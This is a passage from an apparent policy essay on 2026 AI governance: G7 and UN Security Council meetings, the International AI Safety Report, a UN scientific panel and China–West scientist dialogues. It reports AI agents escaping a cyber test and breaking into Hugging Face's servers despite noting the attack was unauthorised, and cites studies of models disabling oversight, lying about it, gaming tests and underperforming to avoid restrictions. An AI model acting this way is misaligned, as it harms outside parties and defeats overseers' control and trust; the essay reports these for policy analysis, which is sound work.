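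Altman sat next to Trump and spoke first among the executives. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that he suggested an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead one. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* notes that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

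The executives also proposed that governments and companies share some of the work of oversight, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The commentary recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. The executives may have been the best-informed people available, but they were also asking for a part in regulating themselves. The named guests included no independent expert who could tell the leaders which of the executives' claims to doubt.

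### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test that measured how well they could hack. Some of their usual safeguards were switched off, but the company had tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway, shared discoveries with one another and searched for answers to problems they couldn't solve. In the process they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over five days.

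Some of the agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised, but it continued. The agents gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's scoring did not work as they had assumed. In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how important this was. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected its models to it. The company then isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training and called the incident a "warning shot".

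This incident resembled the experts' gravest warnings much more closely than Mythos did. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for days. If governments were learning from shocks as Haas describes, they should have made loss of control a higher priority and sought out specialists in it.

Washington's response was modest. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, knew about the incident and was monitoring it (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). Congress was more active. Representatives Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endangered lives or the economy, according to a release from Lieu's office. The House Homeland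 Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing because OpenAI had the records.

OpenAI itself arranged for independent experts at two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate why the models had behaved as they did. The groups published their own report on 26 August. Until then, outsiders depended heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details.

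The White House finished its plan for reviewing frontier models a couple of weeks after the incident became public. It had shown a draft to selected companies, which sent back changes. At a meeting in early August, officials presented the final version but forbade anyone to photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the plan included no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by a model before its release, even though a model had caused such harm in July. The definition of a frontier model was also vague, and one source said that the government in effect expected companies to know when they were making one.

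Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended this way of working at a security conference that month. In remarks reported by CyberScoop, he said that a network of industry contacts could adapt to each breach, whereas government usually wrote rules "in a vacuum". He had a point, since officials couldn't have understood the July incident without OpenAI. But the companies in such a network will not readily tell a government what they would prefer to keep quiet.

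### The Security Council in September

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Council had discussed AI a year earlier, when the expected speakers were the UN secretary-general and two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This time Bengio spoke alongside company heads Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

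Bengio told the ambassadors that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and that independent experts had confirmed it. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Their requests overlapped more than one might expect, judging by the accounts of Stanciuc, Xinhua (*UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026) and Roytburg (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

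| Speaker | Main requests or arguments |
|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast reporting of incidents; secure channels for sharing information about threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements to begin with, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; then ways for states to verify each other's commitments; then a global alert system |
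| Delangue | Wider use of open models, because the greater danger is control of AI by a few companies and countries |

Delangue had evidence from his own staff, who used an open Chinese model after the safeguards on closed American models blocked their attempts to defend themselves. This suited China, whose ambassador urged governments to promote open models and warned against dividing the world into technological camps.

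Britain was the most receptive of the major powers. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said of the company heads that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to put AI safety at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Bengio had made a similar case as an independent scientist, but Miliband found the call for control more persuasive, or at least more quotable, coming from the people selling the technology.

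On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Earlier that week he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His officials were meanwhile discussing with China a channel for reporting AI incidents, so his government was doing more than his statements suggested. Relying on the DOJ makes sense against criminals who use AI, and the June order had told prosecutors to pursue them. It helps much less when AI agents attack a company without human direction.

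### Company heads ask for a slowdown

By September some company heads were also calling for slower development. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again. Roytburg observed that this undercut the industry's usual argument that competition keeps companies from slowing down. Bengio had rejected the same argument in his own speech. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Zuckerberg, whose company was also building advanced models, disagreed with the calls to slow down in a television interview the same week.

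The rules that Altman and Amodei proposed could benefit their own companies. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily afford all the testing and verification the rules would require. Strict controls could also hurt the open models that compete with the closed ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

The objection has merit, but it does not fully explain the resistance in Washington. Sacks had lobbied against the May order, which imposed no requirements and so could hardly have burdened small competitors. It matters for the theory that Altman and Amodei were repeating warnings they had endorsed in 2023, now with real incidents to cite. They still did not persuade the president, although they had more access to him than any independent scientist is known to have had.

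### Whether voters explain the attention

Politicians might have turned their attention to AI because voters were worried, in which case neither scientists nor companies would deserve much credit. Kahn reports that repeated polls found most Americans, including most Republicans, worried about AI's effects on jobs, education and children's mental health. In a survey of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 May, 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such measures and may have worded its questions favourably, but wording alone is unlikely to explain majorities this large.

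More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also signed a letter asking for compulsory testing. This pressure may help explain why Trump signed the order in June after abandoning it in May, but it does not explain the order's contents. Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, yet the order disclaimed any power to license them and did nothing about jobs or schools. Public opinion better explains one result of the Évian summit, a declaration on protecting children online that covered AI chatbots (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

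The timing of the first response is also evidence against the polls as an explanation. Bessent summoned the banks because one model had a particular ability, and voters could have known almost nothing about that model at the time.

### Experts, or whoever had the information

Up to a point, the shocks had the effects Haas describes, making leaders unsure of their position and sending them looking for advice. They also gave the people who had warned about loss of control a real case to describe to the Security Council. A defender of the theory could add that the companies employ many members of the expert community, hundreds of whom had signed the employees' letter in July. Some of their colleagues on Anthropic's technical staff may have explained more than export licences when they went to Washington in June.

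But those staff were there to get their company's products back on sale, and the government needed them because nobody else knew the models so well. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the power to act on it. After the shocks of 2026, the most urgent questions were what Mythos could do and what OpenAI's agents had done, and a professor could answer neither without a company's help. The independent scientists on the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, declined to recommend policies in their July report because they feared this would politicise the evidence.

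A better test is what the American government did when its advisers disagreed. Bengio wanted licensing, Altman and Amodei favoured common standards and incident reporting, and Sacks wanted the government not to interfere. The June order ruled out licensing, and the August framework omitted public reporting of incidents, which independent scientists and company heads both had reason to want after July. Both outcomes were closest to the position Trump and Sacks had held before Mythos. Security officials did obtain classified tests and a period of early access, which suggests they had more influence than the scientists or the company heads. The incident that best fitted the experts' account of the danger changed American policy less than the model that frightened the banks did.

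This fits Cross's version of the theory better than Haas's, because leaders asked for advice and often did not follow it. Britain gives some support for Cross's other point, that experts have more influence if they are established before the crisis. Its government had hired AI researchers in 2023 and kept them, so its testing institute could examine Mythos for itself. In September, its foreign secretary gave the warnings the strongest backing they received from any major power. But Britain had fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States, and less to lose by supporting international standards.

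## What the International AI Safety Report does, and what governments did with it

The experts who warned governments in 2023 did not agree on what caused the danger or what evidence would establish it. The International AI Safety Report is the most serious attempt to fix this. More than 100 specialists contribute to its summary of published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It has given experts something close to a shared account of how people could lose control of AI. But the governments that asked for the report decided that it should not recommend policy, and there is little sign that it has changed what any powerful government wants.

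### Who decides what goes in

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a report on the state of the science. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and would make no "policy or regulatory recommendations". Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and supplied a secretariat to organise the work.

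The rules followed in February 2024, and the UK government said they drew on good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. But they give the chair far more power than any author of a climate assessment has. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. If the members of an advisory panel nominated by governments can't agree on a point of substance, the chair decides. Anyone who still objects to a near-final draft can ask for a footnote or an appendix. The writers must state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree.

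The government wrote these rules for the first report, but the 2026 edition describes a similar arrangement. More than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, produce the text. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society for comment. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the advisory panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

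Many of the panel's members work for governments. In July 2025 the list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page included Canada's chief science adviser and France's national coordinator for AI, but China had nominated a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Japan an executive at Sony. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts. Haas would expect an expert account to enter ministries through this kind of channel.

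The report's writers and advisers hold a much wider range of views than the signatories of any one open letter. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have argued together against extinction forecasts, both contributed to the 2026 edition, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser alongside Geoffrey Hinton. A text that both camps have worked on should carry more authority with officials than a letter from one of them. But it also commits each contributor to less than a letter does. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio, so the presence of both Hinton's and Narayanan's names does not show that they now agree about the danger.

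### Three editions and two updates

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. In a foreword, the British government pointed to "significant gaps in our current knowledge". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the Delhi summit.

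Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field, and published the first of two shorter "Key Updates". The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) reproduces the second, which appeared on 25 November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment, but the new one leaves most of the broader harms to a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The narrower scope gave the writers more room for the hardest questions. It also meant they did not have to settle which harms matter most, the issue that had divided Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender from the signatories of 2023.

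### What the writers concluded in February 2026

The International AI Safety Report found that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Yet the same systems failed at apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. According to the report, current trends were consistent with further improvement, but progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. This range was wide enough for a government to defend almost any policy by choosing one of the three outcomes.

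On loss of control, they set a demanding definition. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining it must be extremely costly or impossible. They then identified three conditions that would have to hold together:

- The systems are capable of undermining human control. In one laboratory study, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents lost track of long tasks.
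- The systems have a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. This could happen by accident, because training can instil the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
- People deploy the systems where they can do damage, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing, or with permission to spend money and run code.

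The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". It says only that expert opinion about the future "varies greatly". Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, and some of this second group believe that AI could cause human extinction. The chapter gives no probability. This would frustrate an official used to climate assessments, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%.

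Still, the three conditions improve on the 2023 surveys, which showed that experts disagreed but not why. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. Someone who trusts monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour can now say which step of the argument they reject. In Haas's terms, the experts share a conditional causal belief, because they agree on what would cause a loss of control but not on whether it will happen.

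Testing was the closest thing experts had to a common standard, but the findings on it are less encouraging for Haas's third criterion, shared tests of validity. By 2026, models could often tell when they were being tested for dangerous capabilities, and some found loopholes that earned a high score without doing the task. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until a model was already in use.

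The International AI Safety Report found that improved safeguards had made it harder for users to get harmful answers out of models, though users could still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It judged that layering several safeguards offered more protection than relying on one. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, most of them under no legal obligation. The chapter on loss of control also mentions research into AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals, which could help to supervise less trustworthy systems. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, works on this approach. The report lists his affiliation, but outsiders cannot tell how Bengio, who as chair had final say over the wording, handled a passage about his own field.

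The International AI Safety Report's main message to governments is that they face an "evidence dilemma". If politicians act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm. This describes the problem fairly, but it gives both mistakes equal weight and leaves the choice to politicians.

### How the findings moved

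Between January 2025 and February 2026, evidence grew for each of the factors that could lead to a loss of control over AI. The International AI Safety Report said that models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight in tests, which made the tests less trustworthy. Evidence on misuse also grew, and several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. When the second edition came out, Bengio said that opinion and theory had driven the debate in late 2023, and that the debate had since become much more mature. According to the report, however, the evidence was insufficient to determine whether current capabilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control.

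The report covered research published before December 2025, and one of its headings reads "long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July made that heading look out of date only five months after publication. OpenAI regained control of the agents, so the incident fell well short of the report's definition of loss of control.

The next assessment came from the United Nations. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) appeared on 1 July 2026. The members warned that science could not guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that agents had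 already broken some. They covered much that the Safety Report had dropped, including children's rights and the neglect of less common languages. But the General Assembly had restricted them to non-military matters, so they left out biological and chemical misuse where it concerned the military. It had also required their work to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so their refusal to recommend measures was not entirely their own choice.

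The panel's tone sharpened after the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief in which the members examined the incident using almost the same three conditions as the Safety Report. Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The members concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do.

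This change is partly due to different definitions. The UN panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That is a much easier condition to meet than the Safety Report's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. But the evidence had also changed. In February the Safety Report had only rudimentary examples, mostly from laboratories, whereas by September the panel had a case in which agents harmed an outside company. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable.

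### What climate and ozone assessments do differently

Governments have tried several ways of getting scientific advice, and each makes a different trade between speed, independence and political commitment.

| | Who settles the wording | Treaty it serves | How it treats remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | None | Describes safeguards and their weaknesses |
| UN panel on AI | The members, by broad consensus | None | Describes safeguards and gaps in governance |
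| IPCC | Scientists write the full report; governments approve the summary line by line | UN climate convention | Compares ways to cut emissions without choosing one |
| Ozone panels | The experts on each panel | Montreal Protocol | Estimate how far and how soon countries can give up each chemical |

At the IPCC, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers with its authors until nobody objects to any sentence. A government that has accepted a finding this way cannot easily disown it later. But a single delegation can weaken or delay a sentence, and a full cycle of reports takes more than five years, so an AI assessment on that timetable would be obsolete before governments approved it.

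Line-by-line approval might also have removed the most important part of the Safety Report, which explains how a system might acquire the wrong goals and resist being shut down. Negotiators had cut a similar passage from the draft Bletchley Declaration. Bengio's team could include its explanation because no diplomat had a veto. The chair's power thus preserved the causal explanation that Haas's theory depends on, with the drawback that no government has had to accept it.

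The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course, in which an advisory council could use two-thirds votes to amend the UN panel's text and approve the final version. This was meant to win political support without letting one government block everything. The United Nations did not adopt the idea, and nobody there reviews or approves the panel's findings. A vote would probably have achieved less than hoped anyway, because a state with leading AI companies would feel little obligation to a text it had voted against.

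Industry engineers and other experts on the ozone panels estimated how quickly countries could give up CFCs. They thereby told governments what deadline would be reasonable, but left the decision to them. The equivalent for AI would be an estimate of when developers could meet a given standard for containing their agents, and what it would cost. Bengio and colleagues give no such estimates, although the rule against recommendations would not obviously forbid them.

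One reason is that makers of refrigerators could eventually replace CFCs, but nobody yet knows how to keep much more capable AI systems under control. The other is that the ozone panels worked for a treaty whose members wanted to know how quickly they could tighten it, whereas no treaty members are waiting for such an answer on AI. Asking industry engineers for estimates would also be risky, because companies might exaggerate how hard it would be to comply with rules they disliked. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, already review the Safety Report but do not write it.

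An assessment that governments have not approved depends heavily on its reputation for independence, and the UN panel has been vulnerable on this point. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, makes a related complaint about disclosure. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. The commentary recommends the agency's more open approach for AI, which seems right for a panel that warns about the power of a few companies.

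### What governments did with the findings

Most official uses of the report have required little of the governments concerned. Australia's industry department put the 2026 edition on its website, and the Australian government's page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The British technology department, DSIT, sent the first full edition to the parliamentary committee that Chi Onwurah chairs, describing it as a scientific evidence base for policymakers around the world. These uses show that officials consider the report respectable, but not that reading it changed anyone's decisions.

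The forewords to the 2026 edition are more revealing because two ministers chose what to emphasise. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote that a shared understanding would build trust, help people adopt AI and bring prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, mentioned two ideas from the AI safety field: tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act if a model reaches a set threshold. But Vaishnaw also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data, a long-standing Indian concern. Neither minister mentioned loss of control. Both praised the report and found support in it for what their governments already wanted, which is closer to borrowing the experts' language than to accepting their explanation.

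Some members of the advisory panel have tried to turn the findings into policy themselves. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* describes how Antonio Krüger, Germany's nominee, used the 2026 edition to call for a German AI safety institute that would continuously advise the federal government. Krüger runs DFKI, a German AI research centre, and was speaking as an expert rather than for the government. His proposal shows how an assessment might lead to a new institution, but at that point it was still a request.

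Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* describes a meeting at which Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and advisers to the report, including Alondra Nelson, discussed the state of the evidence and then the difficulty of turning it into policy. By then the assessment had existed for almost two years. If officials had found it easy to use, the discussion would more likely have been about particular measures.

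The International AI Safety Report notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but this does not show that the report influenced those requirements. Legislators may have acted because of the report, or the report may only record what they had decided for other reasons. A citation in a law would help establish influence only if drafts or testimony also showed that a finding had changed a provision.

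The UN panel's report had a larger formal audience. All 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Tanner and colleagues note that the panel's findings informed the meeting. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The panel could not have said this itself without straining its mandate. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave prominence to the gravest warning. Its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's statement that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching so much agreement so quickly. Neither piece commits the Chinese government to anything, but they suggest that the assessment was acceptable there.

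### The American refusal

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, declined to back the 2026 edition. In July 2025 the advisory panel still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. By February 2026 the list of 29 nominating countries included China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation.

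The officials may have disliked the content, or the administration may have been avoiding international commitments, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Either reason is awkward for epistemic community theory, because the most important government either read the experts' account and rejected it or let its attitude to cooperation outweigh what they had written.

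The American refusal to put its name to the report did little practical damage. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the report, American companies reviewed it, and the rules did not require any government's approval. But Adler and Haas expected a community to spread its ideas abroad with the help of a powerful state. The United States had provided that help on ozone, but it would not back the AI report even though the report made no recommendations.

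### Institutions without a shared policy

The assessment of AI risk has become an institution with written rules and a professional staff, and it continued after Britain changed its government and the United States withdrew. Its people are also building careers across several bodies, as Haas would expect. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers to the Safety Report, sit on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as does Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who represented the United Nations on that advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel has promised another annual report in time for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

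The arrangement has two weaknesses. The UK government (2025) agreed to supply the Safety Report's secretariat only until the participating countries found it a long-term international home, and the British AI Security Institute was still helping to run it in 2026. Both assessments also depend heavily on Bengio, which helps keep their accounts consistent but means the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

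These institutions lack the common policy enterprise in Haas's definition. Their neutrality does not fully explain this, since the IPCC and the ozone panels do not make policy either. The ozone panels could leave policy to others because the members of the Montreal Protocol had already agreed to reduce the same chemicals. The AI assessments have no agreed programme to inform, and their members instead promote separate policies under their own names. Two days after the UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face incident, Bengio asked the Security Council for licences for frontier AI, a request the brief could not make. Krüger wanted a national institute, and Narayanan and Kapoor preferred audits and ordinary security.

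Allowing the Safety Report to make recommendations would not get all these people to support one programme. It might even make the assessment less authoritative. Hinton and Narayanan could both contribute partly because nobody asked them to agree on what governments should do.

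## Whether talks with Chinese scientists changed state policy

American nuclear arms control experts once influenced Moscow through Soviet colleagues who could advise their own leaders, and epistemic community theory predicts that experts on other problems can do the same. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, are the clearest attempt to repeat this with AI. By the end of 2026, China's president had publicly warned about losing control of AI, and the Chinese and American governments had agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. But Chinese officials had taken up several of the scientists' themes before the first dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, who proposed the alert system, was also negotiating over tariffs and had spent the spring worrying about hackers and banks.

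### Five meetings and their requests

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only Turing Award winner. Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before founding an AI research institute at Tsinghua. The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and 19 people signed a statement that came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

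CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted developers to register any model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies, and to submit to independent audits. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. If a system crossed certain "red lines", its developer would have to shut down every copy. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

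They defined the red lines in Beijing in March 2024, when Geoffrey Hinton joined them, along with the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
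- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

A country would get access to world markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Members of the Montreal Protocol had used a similar threat against countries outside it. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account, and it does not name the officials.

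In Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed an international body through which national authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies. Developers of the most capable models would have to make a detailed case that their systems were safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also includes a plan for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims. The scientists had earlier demanded a third of research budgets, but now hoped only that new safety funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of research spending.

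By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the scientists thought some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. They asked for compulsory safety checks, red lines that others could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, which summarises the first four meetings, reports that they again took their statement to senior Chinese officials.

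The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, days after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials. This time the scientists concentrated on criminals and terrorists. They expected people with very few resources to gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains their statement in English and Chinese. The signatories asked for testing before release under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", early access for people who defend computer systems, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) notes that they treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead.

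The change of subject made diplomatic sense, because Washington and Beijing can both fear terrorists without agreeing on whether AI might seek power. The participants in the talks also came closer to Haas's common policy enterprise than the signatories of the open letters did, because they asked for independent checks, thresholds and coordination between states at almost every meeting.

### Who could reach a government

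Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment based on dozens of interviews. Several IDAIS participants were well placed to do this:

- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021.
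- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute. Zeng also signed the extinction-risk statement.
- Fu Ying leads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.
- Andrew Yao has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about AI.
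- Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. The Carnegie study mentions no role for Zhang in the Chinese government, so this link is weaker.

The dialogues had much less access to government on the American side. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories of the first four statements with their affiliations, none of which is a post in the US federal government. Singapore was better represented, since the head of its AI safety institute and a senior official at its media regulator both signed in Venice. The United States has since put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, on an export blacklist. The dialogues therefore had a better chance of influencing China than the United States, whereas in nuclear arms control the US government had listened to its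 own experts first.

### What Beijing had already decided

China's foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, eleven days before the first IDAIS statement. In it, the ministry supported United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The scientists had met privately in October, possibly before the initiative appeared, but the ministry is unlikely to have written it in a few days because of one seminar.

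MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also collects older statements. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi briefed the Council the same month and warned that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI, the institute where Nate Soares works, wants international coordination, so it has reason to choose encouraging quotations, but the dates are not in dispute.

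The idea of human control has an even longer history in China. In 2021, the body that Xue chaired issued norms calling for AI to be "always under human control". Premier Li Qiang made the same point at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, and Xi used almost the same words there a year later. This is the best evidence that Chinese experts influenced their leaders' language, and it begins two years before IDAIS.

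The phrase "global public good" has a less encouraging history. The IDAIS signatories applied it to AI safety in October 2023, and Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper on the idea in July 2024. A year later, Li described AI itself as an international public good and linked this to helping poorer countries acquire it. Li may not have taken the phrase from the scientists, but if he did, he used it to call for sharing AI rather than making it safe.

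The United States also acted before the scientists published their Oxford statement. Joe Biden signed his order on safety tests one day earlier, on 30 October 2023.

### How the Chinese association began

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who had signed the Oxford statement. The next month the Communist Party's Central Committee set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, each apparently hoping to become the national one.

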